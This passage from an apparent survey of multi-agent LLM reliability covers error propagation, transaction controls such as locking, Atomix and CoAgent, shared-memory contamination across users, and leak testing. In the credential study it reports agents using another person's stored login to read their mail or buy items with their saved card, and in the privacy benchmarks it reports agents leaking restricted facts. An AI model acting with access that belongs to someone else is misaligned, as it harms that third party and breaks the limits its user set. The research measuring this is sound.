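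In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They tested six frameworks with three or four agents each. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89.2% did on average in LangChain. The teams included reviewer agents, but these did not reliably stop the error.

In applications with a central coordinator, errors spread much further when they started with the coordinator than with an ordinary worker. In LangGraph, they reached 100% of agents when they started with the coordinator and 9.7% when they started with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. At the clinic, a mistake by the intake agent, which also coordinates the others, would therefore be more concerning than one by the billing agent.

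These rates probably overstate the danger from everyday errors. Xie and colleagues put the notice into the first agent's system instructions, which models are trained to rely on. In a separate test of attacks on the same frameworks, they inserted a false claim as a plain message. It reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most settings, though the highest rate was 46.7%. They also counted agents and final results, so the rates don't measure how many false values would have ended up in a database.

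Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on the error. By step 6, the average was 3.9. This increase is unsurprising. It shows how much more work there is to correct, but not that agents resist a late correction. If the clinic finds the old notice after the agents have finished, replacing it will not change the address in the calendar or in the letter the patient has already received.

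## Transaction controls for agents and what they cost

Several software controls can prevent bad timing from corrupting records, though none would have corrected the outdated address. Most are old database methods that researchers have adapted to agents. A newer control alerts an agent to a conflict and leaves the agent to repair it.

The lost update on the $500 balance is a good test for each method. Agent A posts the $120 insurance payment and agent B adds the $50 fee, but this time B also emails the patient the new balance. The account should end at $430, but without any control it ends at $550 and the emailed figure is wrong.

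### Locking and checking at commit

Under two-phase locking, an agent must lock a record before reading or writing it, and keeps its locks until it finishes. If A locks the balance first, B waits, then reads $380 and writes $430.

Agents can deadlock if they take a shared lock for reading, which several can hold at once, and request an exclusive lock only before writing. A and B then both read $500, and each waits for the other to release its shared lock. The software breaks the deadlock by cancelling one of them, say B. A writes $380, B starts over, and the account still ends at $430.

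Locking guarantees a serializable result if the locks cover everything the agents read and write and each agent holds its locks until it is done. Locks that last for a single tool call are nearly useless, because another agent can write while the first is generating text between its read and its write. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), four agents tried to cancel or readdress the same customer order. Runs averaged 4.97 rule violations with no locks and 4.91 with single-call locks. Locks held for the whole workflow prevented all violations.

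Commit-time checking, which database researchers call optimistic concurrency control, lets agents work without waiting for each other. The software holds each agent's writes in a private buffer and, before applying them, checks whether anyone has changed a record that the agent read. A passes the check, and the balance becomes $380. B fails because the $500 balance it read is out of date, so the software discards B's work, including the unsent email, and B starts over. The account again ends at $430.

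Both methods assume the software can hold back unfinished work or remove it afterwards. Lyu and colleagues point out that many systems agents work on allow neither. For example, a calendar run by another company may immediately accept a booking and show it to everyone. Both methods also assume that starting again takes little time or computation, but an agent has to generate all its text again.

### Compensation in reverse order

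Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the sagas of Garcia-Molina and Salem to agents. The software splits a job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which commits separately, and pairs every step with a compensating action $C_i$. Their example is a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the flight home. If the second hotel has no rooms, the sequence is

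$$T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3,\ C_3,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

The software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and reports the error so that an agent can revise the plan.

Compensation does not recover the insurer's payment, because neither A nor B fails, so nothing triggers a reversal and the account stays at $550. Badly designed compensation can also cause a lost update. Suppose B's fee arrives first and raises the balance to $550, A's payment brings it down to $430, and then the appointment is canceled. Subtracting the $50 fee gives the correct balance of $380, whereas restoring the $500 that B read before it wrote would erase the payment.

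Compensation can clean up after a failed job if someone has written a correct reversal for each step. Chang and Geng state that SagaLLM relaxes atomicity and isolation, yet they also require the final state to match some serial order. Lyu and colleagues object that SagaLLM has no mechanism to enforce such an order between agents and no proof that it holds.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Two agents never competed for one record in these problems, so the tests don't show how well SagaLLM handles such conflicts. They are more informative about memory. After a traffic alert, the model DeepSeek R1 produced a schedule in which a driver set off for an airport he had already reached. SagaLLM logs completed actions outside the planning model to prevent this.

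### Delaying effects until they are safe

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, lets agents call tools freely but controls when the effects become final. It works as follows:

1. Each transaction gets a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order. A gets 1 and B gets 2.
2. Small programs around the tools, called adapters, record what each transaction reads and changes.
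3. Once an agent has finished, the orchestrator seals its transaction, which may then add no more reads or effects.
4. The sealed transaction waits until all earlier work on the same records is complete.
5. If earlier work has changed something the transaction read, Atomix cancels it and tries again. Otherwise it commits.

The waiting rule has a compact form. Let $R(T)$ be the set of records and other resources that transaction $T$ touches and $e(T)$ the highest epoch among its reads and effects. Each resource $r$ has a frontier, which the orchestrator may advance to $e$ only when every transaction on $r$ with a lower epoch has finished. $T$ may commit only if

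$$\mathrm{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T)$$

B therefore can't commit until A finishes. Once A commits $380, the value B read is out of date, so B retries and writes $430. The email is held throughout, so the patient receives only the correct figure.

Atomix delays only irreversible effects, such as emails, and effects it can easily buffer, such as local file changes. Reversible effects, such as hotel bookings, happen immediately, and Atomix compensates for them if the transaction fails. Other customers may therefore see a room become unavailable and then available again.

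In a test, Atomix sent none of the 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because a later step failed or the agent had acted on outdated data. It also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. With compensation alone, 400 of the unwanted emails went out, and with no control, all 500 did. Two older techniques did just as well as Atomix once the researchers had connected them to the email tool. Atomix mainly saved programming effort, since it needed 17 lines of code per tool and the older techniques needed 30 or 50.

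Atomix's advantage over the classical methods is also smaller than the email test suggests. In a test that combined conflicts with random tool failures, 84% of Atomix's runs ended cleanly, compared with 82% for commit-time checking and 81% for locking, differences that could easily be due to chance. Atomix did avoid the delays of locking and the rejected commits of commit-time checking.

These controls depend on correct adapters and an orchestrator that advances the frontiers at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

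### Notifying an agent so that it repairs its plan

The controls above impose a remedy on agents from outside. Lyu and colleagues argue that an agent, unlike an ordinary transaction, can judge whether a change matters to its plan and redo only the affected part. Their system, CoAgent, ranks the agents at launch and aims for the result they would have produced by running one after another in that order.

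Suppose A ranks first. Both agents read $500, and A writes $380. CoAgent then adds a notification with the new balance to B's context, and B must deal with it before its next action. B recalculates and writes $430. If A had corrected only the patient's address, B could have ignored the notification.

Writes can also arrive out of order, with B writing before A. When both agents add to or subtract from the current balance, CoAgent undoes B's change, applies A's and then reapplies B's. When both set the balance to a fixed figure, CoAgent leaves B's $550 in place, because B comes last in the intended order, and relies on B to correct it after the notification.

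Notifications travel only from earlier agents to later ones. Without this rule, two agents could correct each other forever. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent sets $x$ to half of $y$ while another sets $y$ to half of $x$, so each correction makes the other agent's value outdated again.

Under these rules, Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final state matches the serial order, given three assumptions:

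- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone.
- Every action on shared data goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes.
- An agent that receives a notification judges it correctly and repairs exactly what depended on the old value.

The second assumption rules out an ordinary command line, which many agents rely on. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that writes suitable tools on request. Before a tool changes anything, it saves what it will need to undo the change. Over 71 maintenance tasks, this agent wrote 25 tools. The agents using them passed 63 tasks, while an agent with a command line passed 45. The test shows the tools are practical, but it involved no competing tasks.

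### Ten pairs of competing tasks

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on the ten pairs of colliding tasks described earlier, five from office work and five from the repair of running software. They ran each method ten times on each pair. The last column of the table gives the times for the Kubernetes pair, in which one agent copied a faulty image while another was repairing it.

| Method | Speed relative to taking turns | Tokens relative to taking turns | Kubernetes pair |
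|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s |
| No control | About 1.5 | About 1 | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Locking | 1.04 | Substantially more | 53.1 s |
| Commit-time checking | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s |

Uncontrolled agents passed only 13% of trials, but CoAgent came within about 5% of the correctness of agents taking turns and kept most of the speed. Locking was barely faster than taking turns, and commit-time checking was slower.

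The classical methods did badly because the agents surveyed whole systems before starting. Under locking, they held many shared locks and deadlocked 0.81 times per trial. Under commit-time checking, almost any change by one agent invalidated something the other had read, causing 0.95 restarts per trial. In the Kubernetes case, the second agent discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only one setting depended on the image that had changed. With CoAgent, it corrected that setting in a single step, 6.4 seconds after the first agent's repair.

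### Khan's comparison

Khan tested locking and snapshot checking (a form of commit-time checking) on three workloads and judged the classical methods much more favourably.

These workloads produced the stale-generation rates of 1%, 35% and 100% mentioned earlier. In "edit-review", an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes, so the anomaly is certain. In "plan-execute", one agent waits for the other, so it almost never occurs. "Triage" lies in between, with three agents handling a support ticket in overlapping steps. Khan then repeated the runs with each control, using GPT-4o and 100 sessions per combination:

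| Control | Edit-review | Plan-execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot checking | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% came from a gap in the snapshot check, which examined only agents that wrote something. In those three sessions, an agent read the ticket and passed on a decision without saving anything, but another agent had changed the ticket since the first agent read it. The clinic would have the same problem if an agent read an outdated balance and passed it on without saving anything. A stricter version of the check closes the gap by also covering agents that only read.

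Locking raised the token cost of triage by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan's limits of 1.6 and 2.3 times the normal cost come from these results. Locking added little or nothing in the other two workloads. Snapshot checking had no detectable effect on token use in the main comparison. A more sensitive comparison of matched sessions found that it used about 8% more tokens in plan-execute, but the test software was set to cancel 5% of commits at random in that workload, so the 8% doesn't measure how many extra tokens real conflicts would use.

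The overhead was also low partly because the controls discarded work that was never replaced. In edit-review, both controls discarded the reviewer's commit in every session, which kept an outdated review out of the shared data but left no valid review in its place.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Khan's transaction covers a single read, generation and write, whereas Lyu and colleagues' covers an agent's entire task. In a timing study, Khan's full sessions with GPT-4o took about 5 to 9 seconds, while the Kubernetes pair took 50 seconds even with no conflicts. A lock is easier to tolerate for one short step than for a whole task, and restarting a short step wastes less work. However, small transactions protect less, because a failure can still leave a booking without its fee.

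Khan's agents also read a few named items, such as a document or a ticket, so an unrelated change rarely forced them to start again. Lyu and colleagues' agents listed everything in the system. A clinic's billing agent would be closer to Khan's case if it opened only one account, and closer to Lyu and colleagues' case if it scanned all the accounts first.

Contention matters just as much. Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that were bound to collide. When Khan varied the number of collisions in a further experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the extra token cost of snapshot checking rose in a straight line with the abort rate $a$, the share of attempts that the check rejected:

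$$\text{extra tokens} \approx 0.1\% + 108\% \times a$$

Each abort adds roughly one repeated generation, which partly reconciles the papers. Lyu and colleagues found 0.95 aborts per trial across two agents, or about 0.48 per agent. At that rate, Khan's formula would predict about 1.5 times the normal number of tokens, not far from the 1.83 times that Lyu and colleagues measured. The remaining gap may be due to uneven tasks, since an abort wastes more tokens when it hits the agent with more to do.

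Some evidence suggests that heavy contention is uncommon in existing applications. Khan searched 600 traces from the MAST collection and found no stale-generation anomalies. In six scenarios modelled on published example code, the anomalies appeared in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. But the traces that Khan couldn't convert might differ from those searched, and an application built around shared records would be more like the shared-workspace scenario.

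The papers also measured different things. Khan mostly counted tokens and compared them with uncontrolled runs. An agent that waits for a lock uses no tokens, so token counts miss much of the overhead of locking. Lyu and colleagues measured elapsed time, which includes waiting, and compared it with runs in which agents took turns. By their figures, locking took about 1.4 times as long as no control. Khan also estimates that locking slows work several-fold when 16 agents compete for the same data.

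If the accounts software offers a tool that adds or subtracts an amount, using it is probably a better way to protect the clinic's balance than any of these controls. The database can do the arithmetic in one short transaction, so neither agent needs to hold a lock while it generates text. Controls that last longer are for decisions that depend on what an agent has read, such as whether a patient's debt is too high to book another appointment.

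### Emails, payments and misjudged notifications

A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but not any overdraft fee the patient paid in the meantime. CoAgent and Atomix both delay payments and emails. CoAgent does not run the tool until every agent with an earlier rank has committed, and Atomix notifies the agent that the message is in the queue.

Waiting gives up some of the speed of parallel work, and one stalled agent can delay every agent waiting behind it. Waiting also can't ensure that two irreversible actions both succeed. If B has to charge a card and email a receipt, the payment may go through and the email service may then fail permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software outside the two services can't prevent this. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action took effect so that a person can resolve the problem.

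CoAgent's main weakness is that it relies on the agent's judgement. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received the notification but wrongly dismissed it. Lyu and colleagues used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect better models to make fewer such mistakes. That seems likely, but the proof assumes that the agent makes none. In the clinic's case, an agent that dismissed the notification would write $550, just as it would without any control. For a balance, the clinic may prefer a check that always rejects such a write, even if the agent then has to restart.

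None of these controls establishes whether a committed value is true. If the insurer paid $210 and agent A misread it as $120, every method that handles the conflict will still produce $430. SagaLLM's separate checking agents come closest, but they test a plan against facts and limits that someone has already supplied, such as a $5,000 travel budget. Atomix lets developers attach their own test to run before commit. The clinic could use this to compare each payment with the insurer's statement, but it would have to write the test itself.

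### Proposed checks of meaning and reversible services

Sun and colleagues propose making such checks part of the transaction. An agent's work would become final only if it fits the task and the evidence, and a failed step would leave no changes in the files or memory that later steps use.

They built this for a single kind of agent, which answers questions by analysing collections of data files. Part of the check measures how much the evidence supports a decision. For an output $y$ of $n$ tokens (pieces of text) in a context $c$, the confidence of a small language model is the exponential of the average log probability of the tokens:

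$$\mathrm{conf}(y \mid c) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\right)$$

The software computes this confidence twice for the important parts of the agent's code, with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence hardly changes the confidence, the agent may not have used it, so the software makes the agent try again.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same model, Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and each task cost about five times as much. In one subject area, the agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps were not kept out of memory and files. These results support the checks for one agent at a time. Sun and colleagues also propose ways to isolate agents that work side by side, but did not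 measure those methods.

The confidence check would not have caught the outdated notice about the doctor's Thursday sessions either, because the agent would treat the notice as evidence and become more confident in the wrong address.

Mraz and colleagues concentrate on the systems that agents act on. They would have an orchestrator record each task's "footprint", meaning everything it reads and writes in its own context, in the orchestrator and in outside systems. If a task failed, the orchestrator could undo its writes and those of any task that had relied on them, and leave the rest alone. Outside services would have to cooperate by offering five features:

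- They accept a transaction's identifier and can undo everything done under it.
- They treat writes as provisional until the orchestrator confirms them, or else provide a compensation.
- They let a write depend on a condition, such as "only if the balance is still $500".
- They declare whether each operation only reads, can safely be repeated or can be reversed, and how to reverse it.
- They offer cheap private copies of their data, which agents can change and later merge.

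The conditional write alone would stop agent B from overwriting the payment. The fourth feature has begun to appear in the optional tool labels of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The full orchestrator and the set of five features remain proposals.

Mraz and colleagues tested a simpler form of the idea on the Django job. After a parallel run failed, they gave its plan back to the planning agent, which identified the missing dependencies and put the conflicting tasks in order. The repaired plan succeeded with both models they tried. It finished 1.23 times as fast as working one task at a time and used a similar number of tokens. This method requires a failed run first, which is acceptable for code in a test copy but not for patients' accounts.

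If the clinic used provisional writes, nobody else could book a ten o'clock appointment while an agent was deciding whether to confirm it. The calendar would have to release the slot after a time limit, and too short a limit would cancel jobs that were about to finish.

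## Shared memory that carries one user's data into another's task

Transaction controls protect a record while several agents are working on it, but they don't prevent an agent from applying a note to the wrong patient months after another agent saved it correctly.

Many applications keep such notes in one memory for all their users, so that agents can reuse what they have learned. Contamination occurs when an agent wrongly applies one user's stored data or conventions to another user's task. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only cases in which the note was right for the first user and reusing it leaves the second user worse off.

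### One missing label

Suppose the clinic's doctors also use the agents, and Dr Adams prescribes a drug at 0.2 mg per kilogram. Her patients are adults who take 5 mg tablets, so she tells the agent to round each dose to the nearest 5 mg. For a 72 kg patient, this raises the dose by 4%, from 14.4 mg to 15 mg. The agent saves the rule as "round doses of this drug to the nearest 5 mg", without mentioning Dr Adams or tablets.

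Dr Baker later asks for the dose for a 16 kg child who takes the drug as a liquid. The right dose is 3.2 mg. The agent finds the saved rule, applies it and enters 5 mg in the prescription, which is 56% too much. The prescription is a corrupted record, because no agent working properly from true information would have written it. This happened even though no two writes collided and Dr Adams's rule was still current.

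The rounding rule isn't sensitive, so this case involves no leak. A missing owner label can also cause a leak without producing a wrong record. In an example from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a research group's agent saves one member's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished work.

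A stored login can cause both failures. If the agent uses Dr Adams's login for a pharmacy's website while working for Dr Baker, it may read the prescriptions of Dr Adams's patients and file the child's order among them.

### Harmless conventions in someone else's answer

Yang and colleagues test for contamination by running the same request twice. Let $S$ be the shared memory before the first user's session and $S^+$ the memory after it. For a later user's request $x$, the function $R$ retrieves notes and the agent $f$ produces an answer:

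$$y^- = f(x, R(S, x)), \qquad y^+ = f(x, R(S^+, x))$$

The first user's session has contaminated the answer if it made $y^+$ worse than $y^-$. In Dr Baker's case, $y^-$ is 3.2 mg and $y^+$ is 5 mg.

The researchers used two systems, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital databases, in this case MIMIC-III and eICU, and stores each question with its solution as an example for later ones. The other system simulates a Slack workspace, where the agent sees the whole history of its conversations with every user. The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later requests that the agent handled correctly without the convention.

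They distinguish three types of contamination. In semantic contamination, the agent inherits one user's meaning of a term. For example, if one user counts microbiology cultures as lab tests, another user who asks for the most frequent lab tests gets a list that includes cultures. Transformation contamination affects how the agent processes a result, as with Dr Adams's rounding. In one test, a user wanted counts reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". The next user asked how often a patient had visited the hospital and got "nonzero" instead of 1. In procedural contamination, the agent inherits a way of working, such as counting each patient once when the later user wants every procedure counted.

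Yang and colleagues then repeated the tests with a cleaning step. Before the application stored a session, a model rewrote it to keep the core request and remove the user's own conventions. If the model couldn't separate the two, the application stored nothing. The table gives contamination rates with and without cleaning.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
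| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The experiment can't show that contamination is prevalent, although the paper concludes this from the uncleaned rates of 57% to 71%. EHRAgent retrieved four of the only five entries in its memory, and the researchers had made the later requests similar to the first, so the agent nearly always received the convention. The rates measure how often GPT-4o misapplied a convention it had been given, and the results for each type are based on only three to seven conventions per dataset.

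Cleaning worked on Slack because the shared memory there was conversation, so removing the words left the agent nothing to imitate. EHRAgent also stores code, and the cleaning step left the conventions in it. At the clinic, that step might delete the sentence about rounding but keep a program that calls a rounding function. A developer could search for that call, but a procedural convention is harder to find because it can shape the whole program, including which tables it joins and in what order.

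Cleaning removed much less transformation contamination on MIMIC-III than on eICU. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent relied more on stored code for MIMIC-III because writing its own was harder, which would explain the difference. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its queries join three or more of them.

One of their examples is partly an ordinary programming error. A user wanted the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, without its sign. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, which gives the right size only if those are the first and last readings. Cleaning removed the user's wording but not the code, and a later user got 26 instead of −1. Shared memory can therefore spread both one user's preference, such as dropping the sign, and a formula that is poor for anyone, such as this subtraction.

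Most of these failures would be hard for a user to notice. On eICU without cleaning, 98% were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. Yang and colleagues propose writing new code from the cleaned request instead of reusing the old program, but they did not test this.

### Another user's login

A note in the agent's context does no harm if the agent ignores it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates exposure (another user's login reaches the agent), use (the agent acts with it) and a change in the other user's account. The chance of a changed account is

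$$\Pr[\text{change}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{use} \mid \text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{change} \mid \text{use}]$$

The experiments ran in AppWorld, a simulation with apps for shopping, email and payments. A shared memory held 763 logins from 99 invented users. In the main configuration, the five notes the agent retrieved included someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed. But DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in at most 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30.

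Misuse became common when the memory lacked the user's own login for an app and presented a single login belonging to another person as the user's. In tests that created these conditions in every run, each of the seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. DeepSeek Flash used it in 31 runs and changed the other person's account in 10 of those, or 29% of all runs. When the researchers added the user's own login beside the other person's, DeepSeek Flash's misuse fell from 31 runs to 1.

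The same missing label led to different harms in different apps. In the shop, agents often changed the other person's account, such as by placing an order. In the mailbox, they mostly just read the other person's mail, a leak that the count of changed accounts doesn't include. AppWorld's own success check missed many of these errors. For example, DeepSeek Flash passed all nine tests after buying the requested earbuds with another user's saved card.

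Naming the owner in the note prevented nearly all misuse in 305 matched pairs of runs. The agents used the wrong account 92 times when the note read "Earlier session: logged into Gmail", and once when it read "Earlier session for" followed by the owner's name. Placement and format seem to matter too. When a tag naming the owner came at the end of the line, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 misused the login in 23 and 28 of 35 runs, compared with 4 and 3 when the line began with the owner. With a general instruction to use only the requester's logins, they misused it in 13 and 25 runs.

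When the line began by wrongly naming the requester as owner, misuse returned to 32 and 30 of 35 runs. An application should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session in which it saves the note. Guessing the owner later is unreliable. A model recovered the owner of 69% of unlabelled notes, and of none when the usernames were phone numbers. Naming owners in sentences also led the agents to complete three to five fewer tasks per model when the memory contained only correct logins.

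### Shared memory within a team

The PiSAs benchmark labels each fact by whether it suits the task and which users may see it. In its 265 scenarios, which cover nine kinds of decision, several users work on one task through the same application. In one, a hospital coordinator arranging a discharge may learn from the attending physician that the patient is stable, from a physiotherapist that the patient needs help walking, and from a social worker that there is support at home. The coordinator needs those facts but not the private details that come with them.

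Gupta and colleagues compared three layouts on eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, all given a strong instruction to protect privacy. The averages below count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs, so they are higher than single-run rates.

| Layout | Unsuitable facts passed on | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong user | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
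| One agent for everyone | 37% | 100%, by definition | 96% |
| An agent per user, with a coordinator | 26% | 15% | 70% |
| An agent per user, with direct messages | 19% | 16% | 57% |

Giving each user an agent reduced leaks, partly because the agents shared less information overall. Under every layout, 80% to 100% of runs failed in some way, but that figure includes runs in which the agents only missed a fact they needed.

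Adding memory changed where the leaks occurred. The next table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a coordinator. A "hidden" fact is one that the agent's own user is not allowed to see.

| Memory | Unsuitable facts in messages | Hidden facts in agents' contexts | Hidden facts in private memory | Hidden facts in shared memory | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 11.0% | – | – | 58.9% |
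| Private | 13.5% | 0.8% | 9.4% | – | 54.3% |
| Shared | 12.0% | 13.6% | – | 34.1% | 66.4% |
| Both | 11.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 65.5% |

With shared memory, agents sent about half as many messages and leaked fewer unsuitable facts in them. But they wrote about a third of the restricted facts where every user's agent could read them. This is exposure in the login study's terms, since a fact counts as soon as it is in a store that the wrong agent can open. PiSAs empties the memory after each run, so it doesn't measure whether a fact from Monday's discharge turns up in Friday's.

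Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' judgement limits what a better layout can achieve. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. It passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a needed fact, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but that the decision rules excluded. (Some of the last group may be mistakes about the rules more than lapses of discretion.)

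In a further test on assigning work, warning the model that a detail was sensitive reduced violations only from 18.0% to 16.5%. Giving it only the fact it needed, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", reduced them to 4.9%. However, someone has to separate that fact from the sensitive detail, which requires the judgement the model lacks.

The conclusion holds for the tested designs, in which the models decided what to write to a memory open to everyone. It provides little evidence about a memory that checks permissions itself.

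### Four remedies compared

An application can give each user a separate store, filter a shared store by owner, check items after retrieval, or label each item with its proper scope. These remedies stop different failures and block different amounts of useful sharing.

| Remedy | Stops disclosure between users? | Stops misapplication between users? | Sharing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Yes, if nothing else connects them | Yes | Everything learned from other users |
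| Ownership filter before retrieval | Yes, if every path applies it and the owners are right | Only for items marked as private | Other users' private items |
| Ownership check on retrieved items | Yes, if it runs before the agent reads them | Only for items marked as private | The same, and sometimes the user's own lower-ranked items |
| Labels for both validity and audience | Yes, if the labels are right | Yes, if the labels are right | Rules that suit a group but not everyone |

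Each of the first three can block leaks from a pooled memory on its own. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues with invented users. The MemLeak leaks happened because a search of the pooled memory returned other users' entries, and stopping those entries at any one of the three points was enough to prevent a leak.

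Checking notes after retrieval can leave the agent with none. If the search returns only the five best matches and all five belong to other people, the check removes them all, and the agent never receives the user's own note in sixth place. In the login study, such a check reduced DeepSeek Flash's misuse from 35 of 60 runs to none, but it left the memory empty for 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks. Filtering before retrieval lets the search fill those five places with notes the user may see.

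A filter must also cover every way of reaching the data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service whose search returned another group's row in about 44% of attempts despite a filter. An agent could also fetch a forbidden row directly by its identifier. A fix the next day closed that second route, and 36 further attempts all failed. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) also found that the tool AgentMemory failed to keep users' data separate.

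An owner's name is too coarse when several people are present. Dr Baker may discuss a patient with the agent alone and later use it in a meeting with the patient's employer. The owner is the same in both conversations, but the audience isn't. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, stores with each item $m$ the set of people present when the agent learned it, $\mathrm{Aud}(m)$. The application may use the item in a conversation with viewers $V$ only if

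$$V \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(m)$$

The employer wasn't in the first conversation, so the application leaves the item out before sending anything to the model. If the application can't determine who is present, it uses only public items. No forbidden fact got through in any of 79 invented scenarios, as expected, since the rule excludes such facts by design.

Liu accepts that the rule blocks too much. If two doctors separately tell the agent the same fact, the agent can't use it in a meeting with both. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from misapplying what it is allowed to use. If Dr Adams had explained her rounding at a staff meeting that Dr Baker attended, the rule would allow the agent to use that explanation in Dr Baker's session.

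To stop both failures, the application must treat "who may see this?" and "for whom is this true?" as separate questions. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, do so with a system called MIXUA. For each item $e$, $G(e)$ is the set of users and agents for whom it is valid, and $D(e)$ the set it may reach without exposing private information. The permitted audience must lie in both:

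$$\mathrm{Aud}(e) \subseteq G(e) \cap D(e)$$

Dr Adams's rounding rule could be shown to anyone, so only $G$ keeps it from Dr Baker. An insurer's reason for rejecting one patient's claim, by contrast, may contain a lesson that would help every billing agent, but the patient's details must not be passed on with it.

MIXUA assigns each memory item one of four scopes: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. It also sends private and reusable material to separate writers, and the private writer's output can only go into its owner's memory. Wang and colleagues tested it with five invented users and seven agents, mostly on programming tasks. The gains are percentage-point increases in the share of tasks passed, compared with no memory.

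| Memory | Gain | Users' stated preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each user and agent | 4.3 | 80% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 11% |
| Four scopes, with regular review | 16.3 | 89% |

Strict separation thus removed most of the benefit of shared experience, while a system with a single common store failed to keep track of what each user wanted. At most 0.02% of checks on MIXUA found a planted private fact where another user could read it. Preferences leaked more often, in 3.6% of checks with regular review. That figure is more worrying for the clinic, because Dr Adams's rule reached the child as a misplaced preference.

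None of the four scopes fits a rule that applies to only one team. If every doctor who treats adults rounds to 5 mg, the clinic must either store the rule separately for each of them or give it to everyone, including Dr Baker. Ownership labels don't solve this, because a login shows who wrote a rule but not where it applies. Wang and colleagues also require every lesson to state when it applies. A note that began "for adults taking 5 mg tablets" could have protected the child even in a store shared by everyone, if the agent followed the condition.

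## Testing and monitoring for leaks and corrupted records

A clinic that filters its handoffs, protects its balances and labels its shared notes still has to check whether these measures work. It can test the application before any patient uses it and monitor it once it is in use. Both require an oracle, the software-testing term for the rule or judge that decides whether a run was correct.

### The oracle problem

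The clinic's agents have no obvious oracle for deciding whether a result is correct. The intake agent's instructions might be to help the patient book an appointment and give the other agents any background they need. A tester can't tell from these instructions whether the scheduling agent may see a date of birth, or what the account should show if an insurer pays while the billing agent is adding a fee. The tester needs to know which flows of data the clinic permits to find leaks, and which final states are acceptable to find corrupted records.

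Hui and colleagues point out that developers often scatter the rules they do have across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. Developers also tend to write only one or two test cases, for the application's main function. Someone therefore has to supply the missing rules, which experts did for AgentLeak by rating every sensitive field. Other researchers have tried to infer the rules from the source code, the test request, or a second run of the same task.

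### FLARE and rules from source code

Hui and colleagues built FLARE, a fuzzer, which is a testing tool that runs a program many times with variations to provoke failures. FLARE works in four steps.

1. **Extract a specification.** A model reads the application's prompts, tool descriptions and settings, together with the rules of AutoGen, the framework the application uses. It writes down how the agents depend on one another, when the job should end, what each agent should take in and produce, and which tools each may call with which parameters.
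2. **List the possible behaviours.** Another model splits each agent's work into separate tasks and lists every permitted order in which the agents can speak. In the video-making application mentioned earlier, a fixed order allows one path. If the agents choose the order themselves, the voice actor and the graphic designer can swap places, which makes two. The list also includes some misbehaviour, such as carrying on after the job should have ended.
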